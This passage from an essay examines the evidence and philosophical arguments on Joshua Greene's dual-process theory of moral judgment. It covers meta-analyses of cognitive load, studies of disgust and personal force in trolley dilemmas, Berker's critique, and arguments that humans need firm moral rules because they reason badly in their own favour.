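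The average may also be too *high*, because small studies that contradicted the theory seem to have gone unpublished. One negative result outside the journals is Houston's Harvard master's thesis (2010), which describes four online experiments with three kinds of competing task and concludes that such tasks do not disrupt consequentialist judgment. A standard correction that fills in the missing studies reduced the overall effect to −0.02. Another correction made the effect significantly negative, at −0.11, but that method tends to overcorrect, so the result is better read as a sign of no effect than of a reversed one.

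Someone who refuses to push the stranger may care a lot about not killing or only a little about saving the five, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski therefore added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that both concerns count against it. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives separate scores for consequentialist and deontological inclinations. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports that in Conway and Gawronski's own experiment, memorizing a string of characters lowered the consequentialist score. This supports Greene more clearly than the 2008 delay does, but the experiment had only 56 participants. In a separate analysis of 12 studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants, the effect on the consequentialist score was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23.

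The second meta-analysis, *Intuitive deontology?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), covers about twice as many studies as the first. It combined 731 effects from 139 published and unpublished studies, using a model that allows for several results from the same study. It found a "significant but small effect favoring intuitive deontology", with an odds ratio of 1.18 and an interval from 1.10 to 1.26. At that ratio, if half of people gave the deontological answer after reflecting, about 54 percent would give it when relying on intuition.

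Only one of the two meta-analyses reports a significant effect, but their estimates of its size are similar. Converted to the scale of the 2024 analysis, an odds ratio of 1.18 is about 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.13. That overlaps heavily with the earlier interval of 0.00 to 0.12. The larger collection of studies gives a more precise estimate, which is enough to make a similar result statistically significant.

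The best current estimate is that relying on intuition shifts answers towards deontology by a few percentage points at most, and possibly not at all after correcting for missing studies. By comparison, answers to the switch and footbridge cases differ by 60 to 80 points. A defender of Greene can fairly reply that a distracting task disrupts reasoning only slightly, and that people hardly need to concentrate to see that five is more than one. But if people can see the consequentialist answer without concentrating, that answer doesn't depend on controlled reasoning in the way the theory says.

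### Could both answers be intuitive?

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this possibility in 2019. They asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then let them think and answer again. To limit reflection the first time, they imposed a deadline and had people remember a pattern of dots. If Greene is right, people who end up with the consequentialist answer should often start with the deontological one and correct it.

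Quinlan and Cohen report that people made that correction in about 11 percent of cases and gave the consequentialist answer both times in about 74 percent. So about seven out of eight final consequentialist answers were unchanged from the first response.

About 85 percent of the final answers were consequentialist, so most of the dilemmas can't have provoked the refusal that pushing the stranger usually does. The emotional alarm Greene describes may have been weak in them, so these figures don't settle the footbridge case. But the experiment does count against the other half of his theory, that consequentialist judgments come from deliberate reasoning, because most people reached the consequentialist answer quickly and while distracted.

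In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found that people who gave deontological answers were still sensitive to the conflict between their answer and saving more lives, even under cognitive load. This suggests that they recognized the appeal of the greater good without having to reason about it. De Neys and his colleagues propose that a dilemma can trigger deontological and utilitarian intuitions at once, and that the stronger one usually determines the answer. Gürçay and Baron have a similar model, in which both answers are available from the beginning and the choice between them depends on the person and the dilemma.

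If both verdicts can start as intuitions, approving of pushing the stranger might also be a rationalization, with the decision made first and the arithmetic done afterwards. Reflection also doesn't always favour the greater good. In recent experiments, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, which is hard to explain if reasoning mainly serves to overrule deontological intuitions.

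### Disgust, hypnosis and mood

Distraction and deadlines test whether a judgment is automatic, not whether it is emotional. For evidence about emotion, Muehlhauser relied mostly on work by Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues.

In 1993 Haidt's team asked people about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a bathroom with an old flag or eating the family dog after a car has killed it. People's answers about whether an act would bother them predicted their condemnation better than their beliefs about whether it did any harm. Muehlhauser calls this "deontological condemnation", but Greene had acknowledged that most of these acts are poor examples of deontology. One of the few good examples is a son breaking his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every day, since a Kantian has an obvious objection to breaking a promise but not to cleaning with a flag.

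Thalia Wheatley and Haidt went further in 2005 by hypnotizing people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". They then gave them stories containing one of the two words. People judged the acts more harshly when the story included their word. Some even condemned a student who had only chosen broad topics for discussion. When asked why, one said, "It just seems like he's up to something."

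The hypnosis experiment matches Greene's idea of moral confabulation much more closely than the stockings experiment does. People had a strong feeling, didn't know where it came from, and made up a reason that could not have been the real one. This shows that moral rationalization can happen this way, but not how often it does, since the subjects were people who respond well to hypnosis and the feeling had nothing to do with the story.

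Other researchers induced disgust with a dirty desk or a foul smell, and Muehlhauser says that people in these conditions were more likely to condemn harmless acts. He leaves out Greene's caveat that the dirty desk affected only people who pay close attention to their bodily states. Effects that appear only in a subgroup are often false positives. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) later repeated a related experiment, in which a bitter drink had made people's judgments harsher, across many laboratories and found no reliable effect.

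The wider evidence is less negative. Two meta-analyses by Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, support the claim that inducing disgust intensifies moral judgments. They also found that wrongdoing provokes disgust, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations. People may therefore be bothered by Haidt's harmless acts partly because they think the acts are wrong, which weakens the inference from those cases. Even if disgust makes judgments harsher, this would not set deontology apart, since cruelty can disgust a consequentialist too.

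In 2006 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found that putting people in a good mood made them more willing to approve of pushing the stranger in the footbridge case. Greene cites this as evidence that people normally refuse because of a negative feeling, which a good mood can offset. But in 2013 Bernhard Pastötter and colleagues found that the effect of mood depended on whether the question was framed in terms of acting or not acting. A good mood may therefore make people more willing to agree to whatever is proposed, without weakening the negative feeling.

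## If emotion drives deontological judgments, should we trust them less?

Suppose Greene is right that emotion drives most deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives most consequentialist ones. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer conclude that people should discount their deontological intuitions and keep trusting their consequentialist ones. Berker argues that this doesn't follow, because anyone who draws that conclusion either makes a bad inference or relies on a moral intuition that makes the neuroscience irrelevant.

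### Three tempting arguments

Berker begins with three arguments that he doesn't think Greene and Singer strictly depend on, though he suspects they sometimes borrow force from them.

The crudest argument is that deontological intuitions come from emotion and so carry no weight. That follows only if emotion is a poor guide to morality, and a long philosophical tradition holds that emotions help people notice what matters. Berker points out that many patients with damage to emotional regions of the brain make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which makes them an awkward model for anyone who rejects that tradition.

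Another argument is that emotions work through mental shortcuts, which are unreliable. Psychologists can show that a shortcut misleads people about probability because they can calculate the right answer. To check a moral shortcut this way, they would first need to know which moral answers are right, and deontologists and consequentialists disagree about that.

The last argument appeals to evolution. Our ancestors could hurt each other only at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to close-range violence, and we still have it now that we can also hurt people from a distance, for example by flipping a switch that diverts a trolley. But evolution also shaped the abilities behind consequentialist judgments, mathematics and science, so an evolutionary origin can't discredit deontological judgments without discrediting those too.

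Greene agrees in his 2010 notes that none of these arguments works as a deduction. He still thinks automatic, evolved responses are more likely to go wrong in some situations. To show that they do go wrong, he needs a case where they respond to something that doesn't matter.

### The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Berker therefore turns to what he considers Greene and Singer's best argument:

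1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions is sensitive to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So that process is sensitive to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no real authority.

Greene accepts this summary as fair but would weaken its last step. He claims only that the evidence casts doubt on deontological judgments without casting the same doubt on consequentialist ones.

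Berker has four worries. The opening premise may be false, since Greene's original rule for sorting dilemmas failed, and finding a better one may be as hard as solving the trolley problem. Even with a better rule, the features it picks out might matter morally. Whether a killer created a new threat or redirected an existing one sounds much less trivial than whether the killing was "up close and personal".

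A third worry is that deontologists can say consequentialist judgments also go wrong, by ignoring things that *do* matter. They can object, for example, that consequentialists treat a loss to one person as if gains to other people could make up for it. Each side then accuses the other of attending to the wrong features, a dispute that predates the brain-imaging research.

Berker's main worry is that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. The argument would be just as strong without the word "emotional", or if a single mental faculty produced both kinds of judgment. It depends on what deontological judgments respond to and whether those things matter, and Berker thinks people can settle the second question only by moral reflection.

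Berker does allow neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain region that normally distinguishes intentional from unintentional acts is active during certain dilemmas, researchers might check whether intention explains people's answers to them. He compares this to a friend suggesting a theorem that might help with a proof. The suggestion may be useful, but the finished proof doesn't rest on it. Even if a region that was active during obvious errors of logic was also active when people judged infanticide wrong, he says, that wouldn't justify killing babies.

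### What the jury example shows

Greene replies that Berker has confused two claims. The argument needs a moral judgment that science can't supply, but it doesn't follow that science contributes nothing to the argument.

Suppose researchers find that a defendant's race affects jurors' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude from this that the juries are unfair, we also have to believe that race *ought* to make no difference. But the research still matters, because without it we might not know that the verdicts were unfair.

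The example shows that scientific evidence can matter to a moral argument that also needs a moral premise. Berker partly admits this when he says that sensitivity to irrelevant factors would be a "strike against" deontological intuitions. But his main claim was about neuroscience, and the jury researchers only had to compare verdicts. Scanning the jurors' brains would have added nothing to the charge of unfairness.

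Greene mostly concedes that narrower point. He writes that there is "nothing essentially neuroscientific about the argument", and that brain data matter because they support the dual-process theory, which other kinds of evidence also support. He needs the theory in order to show that the deontological judgments are the ones at fault.

Greene also saw that the jury example doesn't challenge his readers' values, because they already oppose racism. So he adds the case of a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love, and he supposes that both have been sterilized. If people condemn incest because of an aversion that evolved to prevent genetic disease, he asks why that aversion should count against a couple who can't have children.

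Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, answers that the evolutionary story is unnecessary. If there is a good reason to condemn the couple, the origin of the aversion doesn't weaken that reason. If there isn't, we should stop condemning them wherever the aversion came from.

Lott's answer is too quick. Many people treat a strong intuition as *some* evidence that an act is wrong, even when they can't say why. That evidence is weaker if psychology offers a good explanation of why they would have the intuition whether or not the act was wrong. So psychology can matter when people are deciding how much to trust an intuition they can't defend. Lott is right that it matters much less once they have a defence.

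### Hands, poles and trapdoors

Greene's best example of an irrelevant factor is personal force. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, define it as force on the victim that comes directly from the agent's muscles. They gave more than 400 people one of four versions of the footbridge case, in which a man named Joe can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack. Greene reports how many people called the act acceptable:

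| What Joe does | Personal force | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the workman with his hands | Yes | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | No | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch far away | No | 63% |

Personal force made a significant difference, but touching the victim or standing near him did not. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found an effect of personal force in every cultural cluster they compared.

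Berker objected that people may have condemned pushing because they doubted it would work. Those who didn't accept that the five would certainly be saved were more likely to condemn the act, and he thought Greene's team had found this rival explanation "without realizing it".

He was wrong about that, because the team had asked people how likely the result was to be as described, better or worse, and had adjusted for their answers. Greene says the adjustment shrank the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 percent. Berker's other complaint is better. The team didn't test what people think of forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint, or tricking him into stepping backwards. If people condemned those acts as strongly as pushing, muscular force would be only one of several features that provoke the same reaction, and some of the others might matter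 morally.

A further experiment included two cases involving personal force. In one, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man off it on the way. In the other, he deliberately pushes the man aside to get there. Only the deliberate push drew significantly lower ratings than cases without personal force. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force matters only when the agent intends the harm. Bago's team confirmed this combined effect in Western countries, but their evidence elsewhere was inconclusive. People therefore seem to be responding partly to intention, which many deontologists think is highly relevant, and partly to personal force, which deontologists don't care about.

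### Which judgment is the mistake?

Hardly anyone defends the view that it is worse to kill a man with a pole than with a trapdoor. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that when people realize that the use of force influenced their judgment, they often reject that factor as irrelevant. So Greene can justifiably conclude that something is wrong with people's judgments about trolley cases.

But a deontologist doesn't have to say that personal force matters. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person's body to stop a trolley will condemn both the pole and the trapdoor. On that view, the people who approved of the trapdoor made the mistake, because the lack of a push made a wrongful killing seem acceptable. One participant Cushman and Greene quote reasoned this way, writing "I guess I was fooled" because the indirect method had seemed more passive.

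Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, make the same logical point. The evidence shows that people treat similar cases differently, which could mean that they are too sensitive to personal force or not sensitive enough to the harm when personal force is absent. Dale and Gawronski note that Greene himself raised this question in 2014.

Greene answers in the notes that consequentialists look only at the number of deaths. That number is the same in all four versions, so intuition, not counting, must have produced the difference. This shows where the inconsistency comes from, but not which answer is wrong. Similarly, a smoke detector that goes off in the kitchen but not in an equally smoky bedroom is faulty, but it would be a mistake to ignore the alarm in the kitchen.

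Greene also argues that unreliable intuitions hurt deontologists more than consequentialists. The main objection to consequentialism is that it has repugnant implications in particular cases, and that objection is weaker if our reactions to cases are unreliable. Deontologists, however, build their theories from those reactions. This is a fair point against philosophers who adjust their principles to fit each new trolley case. But it supports consequentialism only if consequentialists have better grounds for claiming that only results ultimately matter. Greene concedes that deontological thinking might be "generally right" and only imperfectly expressed in our intuitions.

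### Cameras and unfamiliar problems

Greene therefore needed a more general reason to distrust deontological intuitions, and developed one in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient, but they work well only in situations like those that shaped them. According to Lott, Greene says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic responses to be reliable on problems where we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. For those problems, we should rely more on conscious reasoning. If deontological judgments come from the automatic settings, we should trust them less when a problem is unfamiliar.

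This improves on the earlier argument because it doesn't assume that consequentialist answers are correct. It also makes the dual-process theory, and therefore the neuroscience, relevant to the conclusion. Greene's favourite application is global poverty. People feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of them but not a distant stranger whom they could save just as cheaply. He argues that nothing in our evolutionary past prepared us to help people on the other side of the world.

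It is hard to decide which problems are unfamiliar. Greene offers two signs: the problem arose from recent cultural change, or people disagree about what to do even when they agree on the facts. The second sign is weak. Persistent disagreement suggests that someone's intuitions are misleading them but doesn't show whose, and some people may have plenty of relevant experience. The footbridge case is also hard to classify, because killing an innocent person is one of the oldest moral problems and only the guarantee that it will save five others is new. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, argues that Greene should abandon the notion of unfamiliarity.

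The camera argument also depends on the dual-process theory being true. Dale and Gawronski challenge it with a model that Gawronski helped develop. The model separates three influences on an answer: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers estimate all three from dilemmas in which a norm either forbids or requires an act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good. For a footbridge-like dilemma, in which a norm forbids a beneficial act, the model gives:

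P(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

A person approves of acting if they judge by consequences, or if they judge by neither consequences nor norms and lean towards action. For example, if C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5, the chance of approval is 51 percent. If distraction raises I to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the chance falls to about 43 percent. On a standard trolley question, this drop looks like a loss of consequentialist reasoning, although the person is just as sensitive to consequences as before.

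Dale and Gawronski report that this happened in two experiments, where distraction made people more reluctant to act but no less sensitive to consequences. A defender of Greene could reply that reluctance to act is itself deontological, since "do no harm" is a moral rule. Dale and Gawronski answer that putting people in a good mood, which is supposed to dampen the emotional alarm, made them less sensitive to norms but no less reluctant to act. Greene would then have to link emotion to reluctance to explain the distraction results, and to sensitivity to norms to explain the mood results.

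Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, rejects the contrast between the two kinds of judgment more directly, arguing that emotion may drive *all* moral judgments. In the footbridge case, "do not kill" and "save lives" could both be rules with emotional force, and the first usually has more. If so, a general distrust of emotion would count against consequentialists too.

Some of her evidence is disputable. She treats choosing an equal split of money at a cost to oneself as a utilitarian judgment, but Kahane and Shackel regard rejecting unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game as deontological. Her point about alarm-like emotions is stronger. Anger moves people to punish cheats even when the punishers end up worse off, which helps groups cooperate. The sort of emotion Greene wants people to override may therefore be needed to solve the large social problems he cares about.

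Greene's charge of rationalization has changed too. Lott points out that Greene can no longer compare deontologists to Alice, because he accepts that the distinction between means and side effects influences people's verdicts. In the 2014 article, Greene instead accuses them of "intuition-chasing", which means bending their general principles to fit their reactions to cases.

That charge holds only if deontologists have no other argument for their principles, and some do. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that harming someone as a means treats the victim as material for one's own plans, which is incompatible with a community of equals. If Quinn's argument is sound, it supports the principle against harming people as a means, even if an automatic response first suggested that principle. Greene could reply that the ideal of equality appeals to us because of the same automatic responses. Lott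 answers, correctly, that no experiment has shown this, but nobody has shown that it is false either.

Greene's position has become somewhat more moderate. The philosopher Peter Railton objected that moral intuitions need not be fast and automatic, and that Greene's view of them was too negative. In his reply, Greene (2017) agreed that progress in moral philosophy depends on better understanding the mechanisms behind intuitions. This is a reason to examine intuitions individually, but it doesn't justify dismissing all deontological ones.

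### Rules for people who reason badly

Muehlhauser ends his post by saying that even if Greene is right, people may still need deontological rules "because we run on corrupted hardware". The phrase comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave people a tendency to seize power for themselves while sincerely believing they are acting for everyone's good. Someone who concludes that the greater good requires them to break a serious moral rule should therefore suspect their reasoning.

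One of Muehlhauser's commenters argued that a person who concludes that murdering innocent people would do the most good has probably made a mistake. Suppose that killing someone really is for the best in one situation out of 1,000, and that people recognize it when it is, but wrongly reach the same conclusion in 1 percent of the other situations. Out of 1,000 such decisions, they will choose to kill about 11 times and be wrong about ten of those times, so a flat rule against killing would do better than their judgment.

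Other commenters recognized this as two-level consequentialism, in which people choose rules for their results and then follow them firmly without recalculating each time. One commenter had long identified as a deontologist because he didn't want to live among people who would kill each other whenever they thought it was for the best. A conversation with someone trained in philosophy convinced him he was really a "rules-based consequentialist".

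This argument defends following rules, but not deontology as a theory, because it justifies the rules by the fact that people make mistakes. The commenter who raised the point about probability accepted that someone much better at predicting outcomes could be right to push the man. A deontologist would say that pushing him is wrong even for someone who knows for certain that it will save the five.

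A commenter named torekp tried to close that gap. If rational, well-informed people openly agree to live by a rule against pushing, he asked, what could it mean to say that pushing is "really and truly" right? The question is serious, and contractualists have built a moral theory on a similar idea. But torekp is claiming that agreement makes an act right or wrong, which doesn't follow from the fact that people reason badly in their own favour.

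Greene accepts much of the case for rules. He writes that our automatic settings give the right answer most of the time, and that it is good that people don't ordinarily stop to consider whether to keep their promises. Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that Greene's own principles commit him to the stronger view that consequentialism has to be "self-effacing" in some everyday decisions, meaning that people get the best results only if they don't think like consequentialists at all.

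Yudkowsky's argument also limits Greene's advice to reason more when a problem is new. People have little experience to check their calculations against when a problem is new, so they can easily make the numbers favour what they already wanted to do. If a calculation favours harming someone, the fact that the problem is new is a reason to distrust the reasoning as well as the intuition.
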